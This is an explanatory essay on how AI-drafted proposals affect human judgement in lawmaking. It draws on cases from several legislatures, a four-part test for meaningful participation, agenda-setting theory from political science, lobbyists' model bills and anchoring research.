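# Human judgement in governance when AI drafts the proposals

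## Where AI enters the making of laws and policies, and what meaningful participation requires

Parliaments, government agencies and town councils govern largely by approving texts. Somebody writes a bill, regulation, ordinance or budget, other people examine and change it, and a person or body with the authority to approve it puts it into force. A proposal is a text put to people for approval in this way. Until a few years ago, people wrote all proposals. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu had ChatGPT generate a resolution about AI and introduced it as the first piece of federal legislation written by AI, as McQue recalls in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes by predicting likely continuations. A machine draft is a proposal, or part of one, whose wording came from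 an LLM.

By September 2026, AI drafting was no longer new in legislatures. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimated that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, and cited another analysis in which a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature contained AI text. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology flagged 243 of 4,200 British speeches, and found AI assistance in nearly 10% of the motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session, according to LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* The first British figure counts words and the second counts whole speeches, but both depend on recognising an AI's style. Style is weak evidence of who decided what a text says, because a legislator may have dictated every point and used AI only to tidy the sentences, or may have typed in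 a topic and approved the result.

### Six steps in the life of a proposal

Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, follows the textbook policy cycle of four stages: agenda-setting, formulation, implementation and evaluation. That cycle has no separate stage for adoption, and its formulation stage covers everything between the first idea for a text and its final wording. It is easier to see who controls the wording if the process is divided into six smaller steps: defining the problem, gathering views, drafting options, review, amendment and adoption. Medaglia warns that real stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel, and so do these six steps.

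**Defining the problem.** Ministers, legislators, lobbyists and newspapers have traditionally fought over which problems deserve a law. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, to scan existing regulations and guidance for things to streamline. McQue reports that he aimed to cut regulation by a third. A politician had therefore decided that there was too much regulation and how much to cut, while the software looked for rules to cut. In 2026 Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, used AI to help assess the problem itself. For a bill on children's digital safety, its AI-Quryltai platform produced an assessment of the current situation that drew on citizens' appeals, the concerns of parents and experts, and foreign practice, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using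 AI-Quryltai platform*.

**Gathering views.** Officials hold hearings and written consultations, and civil servants read the replies. The British government now uses an AI tool called Consult to sort consultation responses into themes. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in which three New Zealand ministries tested three different LLMs for summarising and analysing submissions. AI may also write the submissions. In Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, points to a tool that uses AI to object to British planning applications. An LLM can therefore end up summarising what another LLM wrote, when neither the sender nor the official receiving it has read much of the text.

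**Drafting options.** Drafting has been work for specialists. In New Zealand a single body, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, drafts all the country's legislation, and in US federal agencies writing and revising a complex regulation can take months or years. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation demonstrated a faster method, using AI, to more than 100 of its staff, ProPublica reported the following month. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into the department's version of Google's Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public document in which an agency sets out a rule it plans to make. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Another noticed that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a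 later meeting "We want good enough" and said that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes.

The Kazakh bill shows how hard it is to separate wording from substance at this step. Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, says in Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* that AI does not determine the content of public policy. In the same article, the deputy speaker, Dinara Zakiyeva, says the AI platform "helped develop a set of measures", including parental controls on all platforms, and such measures are policy content. Both statements can still be true, since the deputies reviewed and refined every AI-generated suggestion with outside lawyers and experts, and the bill has gone to the government for its own review. Whether they are both true depends on how much the deputies changed the suggestions, and no figure for that has appeared.

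**Review.** Human review means a person's examination of a machine draft before adoption, however thorough. Senior drafters, committee staff and government lawyers have always reviewed drafts, and now they must check AI drafts too. Lawyers in the US Congress say that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to draft (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). AI can also help with review. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a fault in draft legislation that let online casinos escape tax, at a cost of about €2 million a month. The prime minister then urged parliament to consider such tools. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that analyses and classifies legislative material. It is adding an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT, according to Stokel-Walker. A general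 chatbot isn't tied to any one of the six steps, so its influence is hard to trace.

New Zealand ran a more contained trial in 2025. Each bill there opens with an explanatory note that states the policy behind the bill and goes through its provisions clause by clause, according to New Zealand Legislation, the official website for the country's laws. The Parliamentary Counsel Office and a technology company, Catalyst, tested whether an LLM could produce a usable first draft of the clause-by-clause part, for amendment bills only. Ordinary software split up the documents, and the LLM wrote only the summaries. It did much better on small pieces than on whole bills, according to an Apolitical case study that discloses it was partly written by AI. Bigger models generally drafted better, but their mistakes were harder to catch. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting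 with AI* describes how the project responded by fine-tuning a small model on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation and showing drafters several versions side by side, so that they would keep comparing and judging. Nobody measured whether any of this saved time. The LLM never touches the bill itself, but many legislators and members of the public will understand the bill through its note, so an error there can mislead them even if the bill's own wording is correct.

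**Amendment.** Members of a legislature propose changes to the text. Italian senators sometimes table large numbers of amendments that differ by only a few words to slow a bill down, and the Senate has introduced an experimental system that groups similarly worded amendments. The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, says the system uses text clustering, a form of AI that, unlike a chatbot, sorts existing text without writing any. Staff still have to check each group, because changing "may" to "shall" changes a sentence's legal effect. The IPU also has a more ambitious design for a system that drafts amendments. It lists "minimal human intervention" as a measure of success, which treats a person's changes as a defect. By contrast, Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, told members in November 2026 that AI can help to draft amendments but that members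 remain personally responsible for all legislative decisions, as Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

**Adoption.** People still cast the votes. New Zealand Legislation lists seven stages for a bill, from introduction to Royal assent, and a person or an elected body makes the decision at each one. The nearest thing to AI at this step is another IPU design, for software that would calculate the order in which amendments come to a vote. No parliament is yet reported to be running it. People now use LLMs in the earlier steps but have kept this last one almost unchanged. By the time of the vote, however, the text already contains most of the choices.

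### What an LLM adds to a short prompt

Those choices get there through the way an LLM writes. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that the model splits the prompt into tokens, which are common fragments of words, and turns them into vectors of numbers. From these it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from the model's training text, so the output is more likely to contain wording that is common in that text and largely lacks what is absent from it. Because the pick involves chance, the same prompt can produce a different text the next time.

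Suppose a council clerk asks an AI, "Draft an ordinance limiting short-term holiday rentals." The council has decided only that it wants a limit. A finished ordinance must also specify how many nights make a rental short-term, whether a widow letting her spare room counts, what the fine is, who inspects, and what happens to an owner who bought a flat last year in order to let it. Unless the clerk asks for blanks or a list of open points, the AI will most likely fill in a number of nights and a sum of money, and both will tend to resemble what other places have enacted. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries about this pull towards past practice, McQue reports.

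Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how LLMs fill such gaps. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent results remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the outputs against all 60. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as a warning needed only in certain weather. The low figure is a concern for lawmaking because exemptions and transitional rules are conditional. When a developer updated a model, performance on an unstated requirement was also almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20%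 as performance on a stated one.

These tests used GPT-4o, o3-mini and versions of Llama 3, all of them old by now, and none of the tasks was legal drafting. Current models probably guess better, as the stronger models in the study did. But better guessing helps less when the missing detail is a policy choice. Whether a traveller to China needs a visa is a matter of fact, so a guess about whether to mention one can be right or wrong. No such fact determines the fine for an unregistered holiday flat. A more capable LLM will come closer to the figure a typical council would choose, but the council it is drafting for still won't have made that choice itself.

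### A four-part test

A final vote is therefore not enough to show that people decided. Two older bodies of work, one on controlling machines and the other on sharing power, suggest what to look for instead.

The first comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that a person who presses a button may have much less control than someone far from it. They proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different.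 The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

In lawmaking, the "system" is the whole drafting arrangement, including the LLM, the clerk, the committee and the vote. Tracking requires that the text follows people's reasons, and tracing requires that somebody understands the text and takes responsibility for it. Neither condition specifies whose reasons should count, so an autocrat with a reliable LLM and a competent secretary could satisfy both.

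Sherry Arnstein's article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks the ways in which authorities involve citizens on eight rungs, from the bottom up: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two lowest rungs as attempts by officials to educate or "cure" participants. The next three are tokenism, in which people may hear and speak but have no assurance that officials will act on what they say. Citizens have a share in the decision only on the top three. The ladder measures who holds power over a text but not whether they understand it, so a citizens' assembly with full control over a text that none of its members understood would stand on the highest rung.

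Each account covers a gap in the other, and combining them is this reference's own choice; neither Arnstein nor the two philosophers proposed the test that follows. Participation counts as meaningful when the answer to all four questions is yes:

1. Did people have real alternatives?
2. Did they understand what they approved?
3. Would the text have differed had their views differed?
4. Can someone give reasons for it and answer for it?

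The question about alternatives comes from Arnstein. Being free to reject a text means little if rejection leaves the town without a budget, so it matters who could have proposed a different one. The requirement of understanding slightly extends the tracing condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply to at least one responsible person, to everyone whose approval counts. It is fair to expect voters to know what the text will do, to whom, and which main choices it settles. That is already demanding, and expecting every voter to master every cross-reference would be unreasonable.

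The third question applies the tracking condition to citizens' and legislators' views instead of the operator's reasons. The report calls this property responsiveness, meaning the degree to which the adopted text would have differed had the participants' views differed. It concerns participants as a group, since one letter among thousands will rarely change a clause and perhaps shouldn't. Responsiveness is almost impossible to observe with human drafters, because nobody can rerun a committee with different letters. If an LLM writes the draft, officials could rerun it with an altered set of views and compare the results. They would need many runs with each set of views, because the wording varies between runs and a difference between two single drafts might be chance. This would test only the drafting step, and officials would still have to guess whether the committee and the vote would have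 followed the altered draft.

Answerability is another form of tracing. Fourie and colleagues propose a working rule that a specific person should be answerable for each decision to which an LLM contributed. US law also requires answerability in rulemaking, since agencies must base their rules on reasoned decision-making and a court can strike down a rule that falls short. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. For example, one staff member told ProPublica that the presenter at the Department of Transportation demonstration had dismissed most of what goes into the preambles of regulatory documents as "word salad", which Gemini could produce. An agency uses the preamble to explain why it wants the rule. If an LLM writes that explanation after someone types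 in a topic, the document may give reasons that no official ever held.

In his legal framework, Mauro Zamboni distinguishes supplying knowledge from exercising legislative judgment, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026).

### Two views of why participation matters

How worrying a failed question is depends on the purpose of participation, which political philosophers dispute. On one view, participation is a means to better decisions, because residents know which street floods, opponents find the loophole, and officials who must face both take more care. Richard Arneson defends a strict version in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that people should have a say to the extent that this produces better results. On the other view, participation is a right, whether or not it improves decisions. Jeremy Waldron argues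 in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree about justice but must live under one law each have a claim to share in settling it. Mushkani and colleagues, who write about who should govern AI itself, draw on both views. They say that communities hold local knowledge that experts lack, and that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected.

Suppose a town adopts an AI-drafted bylaw on flood protection that no councillor or resident has read. Five years later, engineers agree that it is the best flood bylaw in the country.

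Someone who values participation for its results would find little wrong with this bylaw but would object to the habit of adopting texts unread. A council with that habit will sooner or later adopt a terrible text, and this council had no way of knowing that the bylaw wasn't one. On the rights view, the residents were wronged on the day of the vote, and the engineers' praise doesn't repair that, just as managing a competent adult's money brilliantly doesn't excuse a guardian for taking control of it. The four-part test doesn't settle which view is right. By that test, understanding was absent and answerability was hollow, because the mayor can resign over the bylaw but can't explain why houses must stand thirty metres from the river. Responsiveness is less clear. If the clerk had put the residents' letters into the prompt, different letters might well have led to a different bylaw, and the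 text would then have followed residents' views even though no person had worked out how to act on them.

If trials showed that unread machine drafts were reliably better than drafts committees had worked on carefully, supporters of the results view would have to give up the requirement to read them, perhaps keeping some spot checks. Supporters of the rights view would still insist on reading, but they have to account for the fact that legislators routinely vote on bills they haven't read. Calo remarks in McQue's article that twenty-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. The usual defence of that arrangement is that senior staff vet the intern's draft, and that anyone who doubts a clause can ask the intern what it was for. An LLM will also produce an explanation when asked, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how the clause came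 to be there, and the person asking usually has no way to find out.

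## Who chooses the options: the power to set the agenda

A council that votes on a finished draft compares it with the status quo (whatever remains in force if the draft fails), rather than with the other drafts someone could have written. Political scientists call whoever decides which options reach a vote, and in what order, the agenda-setter. Since the 1970s, they have worked out fairly exactly how much an agenda-setter can get from voters who are free to reject a proposal. Most of that work predates LLMs, but it carries over well because it is about which options reach voters and has little to do with how those options were written.

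### One offer, yes or no

Suppose a town has to settle a single number, such as its school budget, and each resident has a preferred amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The median voter is the resident in the middle when everyone is ordered by preferred amount, and her preferred amount beats every other in a straight majority vote. Economists therefore tended to assume that public spending settles near the median. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, objected that this happens only if somebody proposes the median amount. In many American school districts, nobody had to propose it. The school board put one budget to a yes-or-no referendum, and if residents rejected it, the district fell back on an amount that the law specified.

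Their agenda-setter wants the largest budget he can get. He may be sincere, since a school superintendent can believe that schools matter more than anything else the town buys. He knows what every voter wants, and a voter will accept any budget that leaves her at least as well off as the status quo. So he looks for the largest budget that at least half of the voters will accept.

If preferences are symmetric, so that a voter minds ten too much exactly as she minds ten too little, the answer takes one line. Write m for the median voter's preferred amount, q for the status quo and x for the proposal. She accepts x whenever

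|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

or in words, whenever the proposal is no further from what she wants than the status quo is. If x is higher than q, everybody who wants more than she does accepts it too, so her yes brings a majority with it. When the status quo lies below m, the highest budget that can pass is therefore as far above m as q is below it, which is 2m − q.

If the median voter wants m = 50 and the status quo is q = 20, anything from 20 to 80 passes. Under a closed rule, where voters may only accept or reject the proposal, a setter who wants 90 proposes 80 and gets it. The median voter is then no better off than if the schools had stayed at 20. Under an open rule, where voters may amend the proposal, someone moves 50, which beats every alternative. The voters want the same things in both cases, so the difference of 30 comes entirely from the rule about who may propose.

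The setter's power also depends on how bad the status quo is:

| Status quo | Proposals that pass | What a setter who wants 90 gets under a closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 |

In the last row, the setter does best by proposing nothing. Under an open rule he would have even more reason to propose nothing, since others would be likely to amend any proposal of his down to 50. He can still keep a subject off the agenda under an open rule, unless somebody else can raise it.

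Oregon offered an unusual test of the setter model. Its school boards could levy a sum each year without asking the voters, and the law tied that sum to what the district had spent in about 1916, plus 6% a year. Some districts had spent so little in 1916 that sixty years later their fallback was still close to zero, and a no vote there threatened the schools themselves. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more than districts with a generous 1916 base, other things being equal. Their 1979 follow-up, *Bureaucrats versus Voters*, reported Oregon results consistent with the model. Romer and Rosenthal were also wary of a bill then before Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes from zero every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but a fallback of zero would give agencies the strongest possible threat against anyone who wanted to reject their proposals.

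The formula requires symmetric preferences. In the more general version of the model, which voter's consent the setter needs can depend on the status quo. In one example, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge, and different voters become decisive as the condition of the old bridge improves. If the old bridge is bad enough, the setter can pass a sum so large that all three would rather have spent less. The model also assumes that everyone votes, that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that there is only one vote. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Laboratory experiments still give it some support. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, ran some committees under simple majority rule and others under a closed rule. In all cases the groups'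 choices fell fairly close to the core, the set of outcomes that no group with the power to overturn them would want to overturn.

### The order of the votes

Budgets are simple in one respect because their amounts lie on a line. But an ordinance usually settles several things at once, so the order of voting can matter as much as the list of options.

Go back to the council that is thinking about holiday rentals and give it three members and three options: a cap on nights (A), a licence fee (B) and no change (C). The first member ranks them A, B, C. The second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Taken in pairs, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the majority goes round in a circle. If the chair pairs two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the latecomer always wins:

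- A against B, then A against C: no change wins.
- B against C, then B against A: the cap wins.
- C against A, then C against B: the licence fee wins.

Members who see this coming can vote tactically. If the chair puts the cap against the fee first, the first member can work out that the cap, her favourite, would lose to no change in the second round. She therefore votes for the fee, which then beats no change. The chair can still get the result he wants by choosing a different order, because each order has a different winner even when all three members vote tactically.

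*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that such circles are close to unavoidable once a decision has two or more dimensions. Every possible ordinance can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the number of nights on one axis and the fine on the other. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever points are closer to it, and a majority decides between any two points. Either some point is unbeaten, or a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. With an odd number of voters, an unbeaten point exists only if every line that divides the voters' favourite points evenly passes through it, which almost never happens.

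An agenda-setter who knows everyone's preferences could exploit this to lead voters from any status quo to any policy, provided that people vote sincerely on each pair and he can put up as many proposals as he likes, in any order. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption about distance and got nearly the same result. He added that the sequence of votes may end at a policy that is worse for everybody than some other available policy.

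The simplest example of how that could happen involves money. Suppose three districts vote on how to divide a fund of 100. The chair has no vote, but he makes the proposals, and his own office gets a share.

| | North | East | South | Chair's office | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
| First proposal | 35 | 35 | 0 | 30 | North, East |
| Second proposal | 36 | 0 | 10 | 54 | North, South |
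| Third proposal | 0 | 5 | 15 | 80 | East, South |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but after three of them every district is much poorer than it was at the start.

Actual legislatures don't often behave like this, and *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains some of the reasons. A setter who must announce the whole agenda beforehand lets voters vote tactically, which narrows the range of results he can reach. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the status quo in the last vote, so the winner has to beat it. For the rental council, that means the cap can't win, since it loses to no change, and a chair who wants reform should offer the licence fee by itself, which returns him to making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Feld and his co-authors also found that the geometry of voters' preferences pulls outcomes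 towards the middle. When voters' favourite points are spread fairly evenly around a common centre, leading a majority away from it takes a long and erratic series of proposals, often too long to be practical.

More recent theory weakens one of these protections. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) assumes that voters look ahead and that the setter can't commit to future proposals. His only power is to write a new proposal after each vote, tailored to whatever has just passed. Given enough rounds, he still gets his favourite policy, whatever the starting point. The result needs a condition on preferences, roughly that for any policy other than his favourite, some change would please both him and a majority. The school budget fails this condition (at 80 the setter wants more and most voters want less), while dividing money usually meets it.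 Redrafting after every vote used to require staff on standby, but an LLM can do it in minutes.

### The flying club

Ordinary committee members don't calculate chains of majority votes, so the theorems leave open whether an agenda can influence how real people vote. Plott and Levine, two academics who belonged to a large flying club, had a chance to find out, which they described in 1978 in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. The club had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets of aircraft to a few hundred and planned to choose among them by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the aircraft and helped set the agenda. They organised the decision as a series of votes, each of which eliminated some of the remaining fleets, and the club chose the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

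That could have been luck, so Plott and Levine tested the idea in the laboratory. Members of the experimental committees earned different sums depending on which option won. At each vote the committee split the surviving options into two sets and kept one. It is hard to say how a rational person should choose between sets, and Plott and Levine assumed that people use rules of thumb. Some choose the set that contains their favourite, some avoid the set that contains the option they dread, and some go by the average. Since nobody can know which rule a given member will follow, they treated the choice of rule as random and predicted the likely majority. Agendas designed this way influenced what the committees chose, though Plott and Levine thought their principles needed improvement and claimed the effect only "within a range of circumstances".

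Members of those committees could barely communicate, whereas members of a real council talk a great deal. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), acknowledges that although the agenda's influence is clear under such limited communication, nobody had yet isolated the full range of circumstances in which it holds. A chair who abuses the position may have little to fear from the committee. In a later experiment, reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs arranged a known series of proposals to suit themselves. The other members mostly did not punish them for it, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

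### A drafter that wants nothing

Every agenda setter so far has had a preferred outcome. An LLM may have no view on holiday rentals, and a clerk or committee puts the proposals to a vote, but the LLM can still narrow the choice. Take the town with m = 50 and q = 20 again, and suppose the clerk asks an LLM for three options and gets 65, 70 and 75. All three would pass. The council debates them properly and picks 65, the option closest to the median member's preferred 50. The council never had 50 as an option, though nobody decided to leave it out.

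An LLM setter isn't obviously worse than a human one. A superintendent who wants the biggest possible budget will propose the most that voters will accept. An LLM with no stake in the budget has no reason to look for that limit. Without other instructions, it will tend to propose whatever is common in its training text, which in a fairly typical town may well be closer to 50 than anything the superintendent would have offered. So by Romer and Rosenthal's own logic, a town might sometimes do better with the LLM. The risk is greater for an unusual town, such as an island where half the houses are empty in winter. Clerks who all rely on the same LLM will also make many of the same mistakes, whereas their mistakes would differ if they each wrote from scratch.

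How much the options vary is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes from other kinds of writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave open-ended requests to a large number of LLMs. Each LLM tended to repeat itself, and different companies' LLMs gave very similar answers, so using several products may add little variety. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most produced some version of a river or a weaver. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer what sounds familiar. They also found that variety in creative writing rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 when they changed the prompt to ask for several answers with the probability of each, instead of one answer at a time.

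Neither study looked at ordinances, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to them. Researchers usually measure variety by how similar two texts are in wording or meaning, which is a poor guide to how much laws differ. Two ordinances can share hardly a sentence and set the same cap, or be identical except for the size of the fine. A useful test would pull out the choices in the AI drafts (the number of nights, the exemptions, who inspects) and compare their spread with that in human drafts written from the same brief. Spread alone isn't enough, though. Drafts at 65, 70 and 75 nights leave the council with one real direction, while drafts at 30, 50 and 75 let it choose. Either set could satisfy a rule that requires several drafts.

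LLMs can also add options. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that traditional methods of combining preferences can only pick from a fixed list, whereas an LLM can write a new option that more people might support than any on the list. If a town's debate has narrowed to a choice between 20 and 80, a machine draft at 50 would be useful. But it helps less than it seems to on McKelvey's map, where every point loses to some other point. The new option would lose to another point too, and a further request to the LLM could in principle produce it. The result then depends on when the requests stop, and whoever decides that has much of the power that the chair had over the order of votes.

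A machine draft can affect the vote even when the list of options is fine, because voters respond to what they believe about the options. Lupia (1992) built a version of the setter model for referendums in which voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal and aren't sure what the setter wants. That seems realistic, since people know what their street is like now. In the example, voters who mistake a proposal of 90 for one of 70 will pass it, although they would have rejected it if they had understood it. An LLM that writes both the ordinance and its plain-language summary could produce that mistake without anyone intending it. The summary could also make the status quo sound worse than it is. Voters who believe they are at 10, when they are really at 20, will accept anything up to 90.

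### Clerk, vendor and training text

If an option never reached the council, it matters who could have proposed it. When an LLM helps draft the proposals, there are at least three candidates.

The official who writes the prompt is the most obvious person choosing the options. A clerk who asks for an ordinance "limiting" rentals has already excluded one that encourages them. The clerk also decides whether to ask for one draft or five, and which of them the committee sees. This is ordinary agenda-setting, done faster. Organisers can hold the same power even in projects meant to involve the public. In one exercise that Lazar and Manuali describe, participants debated policies for AI and an LLM turned their statements into new proposals. The facilitation team wrote the discussion guide that people read first, selected the proposals for the initial slate, and chose the experts who refined them.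 Participants could then comment and vote, which left them much better off than voters facing a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, but the organisers had shaped the slate they voted on.

An official in a hurry can also give away the power to set the agenda. Somebody who has to produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, as the US transportation department's general counsel wanted, will probably take the first version that looks complete. In that case, whoever shaped the LLM's defaults chooses the options.

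Some of those defaults come from the vendor. The company that supplies a drafting tool can attach standing instructions that the clerk never sees, decide what the tool refuses to write, and replace the LLM with a newer one in the middle of a project. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) trace how an AI system is developed, from the decision to build it, through data collection and labelling, to the choice of training objectives. They note that a small number of people usually make the important choices centrally, and would like to see collective input at each stage. The case for this seems stronger when an ordinance concerns data centres or the rules for buying AI software, since an AI company could plausibly care about either. It may seem excessive for rental ordinances, because it is hard to imagine such a company caring how many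 nights a flat in a seaside town is let.

Other defaults come from the training text, and there may be nobody to hold responsible for them. If thousands of published ordinances exempt owner-occupiers, an LLM will tend to exempt them too. The vendor's staff selected the text in bulk and probably never considered owner-occupiers.

The clerk, the vendor and the training text all influence the draft, and a town could partly separate their effects by experiment. If rewording the request changes the policy in the draft, the clerk has a lot of influence, possibly without knowing it. If rewording does little but switching to another company's product changes the policy, the vendor's choices matter more. If every product includes the same exemption, the most likely explanation is the training text they share.

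### Lobbyists were there first

Legislators might reasonably be unconcerned about AI drafting bills, since they have seldom written their own. Staff, ministries and, quite often, interested parties write them. A 2025 discussion paper, *No Way Out*, treats interest groups as a second channel of manipulation alongside the agenda-setter, and notes that the literature on them is equally influential.

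The best evidence comes from model bills in American state legislatures. A model bill is a template that an outside organisation writes for legislators in many states to introduce as their own. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare close to a million bills with known templates. It found more than 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that were copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of those had become law. Some had misleading names. The Asbestos Transparency Act, for example, made it harder for people with asbestos diseases to get compensation. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, studied templates from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and conservative legislators draft bills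 together. The group had the most influence where legislators had little time and few staff to develop their own policy.

The objection is right about the past, and a legislature whose members write their own clauses is the wrong baseline for judging machine drafts. But bias in machine drafts may be harder to trace. A model bill has an author who wants something, which is its great fault but also how journalists could catch it. They had the templates, so they could match the wording and ask who paid. An LLM's draft has no template to match, because the wording differs each time, and if it leans in some direction there may be no sponsor to expose. Lobbyists can also use an LLM to rewrite a template in fifty different ways for fifty states, and software of the kind the journalists used would then have trouble finding the copies.

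Hertel-Fernandez's finding also gives some reason for hope. If legislators copy because they are short of staff, an LLM gives a part-time member a new alternative to the lobbyist's text. She might ask it for a bill that does the same job without the clause that helps the sponsor, or ask what the template would do. It is hard to say how independent that makes her. The model bills that passed are now in the statute book, which is the sort of text that LLMs train on, so some of the lobbyists' wording could reappear in the LLM's answers without attribution.

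### If everyone can write a counterproposal

The part-time member is one case of the broader claim that easier drafting weakens agenda-setters. Romer and Rosenthal give this claim its best theoretical support. They trace the setter's monopoly to "barriers to entry" in the formulation of alternatives, and cite California's ballot initiatives as a case where formulating a new alternative is costly. They also note that people who want less spending would gain a lot from breaking the monopoly, but leave open whether competition would bring spending back to the median or leave the setter with some of his power. In the example, one rival is enough, because she would win if she could get 50 onto the same ballot as the setter's 80, and a setter who expected this wouldn't propose 80.

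LLMs make proposals cheaper to draft, so a residents' association that could never have afforded a lawyer can now bring a plausible alternative ordinance to a meeting. But the text also has to reach a vote, and an LLM helps less with that. A California initiative still needs more than half a million signatures, and a council under a closed rule may receive forty well-drafted counterproposals and vote on none. Cheaper drafting should therefore help challengers most where anyone present can move an amendment, as at an open town meeting, and least where one body decides which proposals get a vote. There it may even help that body, which can now revise its own text after every vote, much as the agenda setter does in the theory of Ali and his co-authors.

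Too many alternatives are also a problem, because somebody has to read them. A council with four hundred counterproposals will probably need software like the Italian Senate's to sort them into groups. If the council only has time to discuss one from each group, whoever chooses that one sets the agenda.

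## How working from a machine's draft changes people's opinions

The setter model treats voters' preferences as fixed, but a draft may also change them. Suppose the median resident wants a school budget of 50, then reads the superintendent's proposal and decides that 60 is about right. If the status quo is 20, she will now accept anything up to 100, up from 80. For every unit the draft adds to her preferred amount, the setter can ask for two more. An open rule doesn't protect her, because an amendment to 60 now beats every other amount, and the town spends ten more than she wanted before she read the proposal.

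This also makes responsiveness harder to judge. If working from the draft has already moved people's views closer to it, the text will match their views and the council will look more responsive than it was.

A machine's draft could change people's opinions in at least three ways. People may adjust too little from its figures or wording, which psychologists call anchoring. They may adopt a view while writing with a tool whose output favours it. Or they may find the draft's arguments convincing. One person working with a chatbot could experience all three, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

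### Starting from someone else's draft

The classic demonstration of anchoring used a plainly arbitrary number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. The number of nights in a machine draft resembles what other towns have chosen, so a clerk has a better reason to stay close to it than people had to stay close to the wheel's number.

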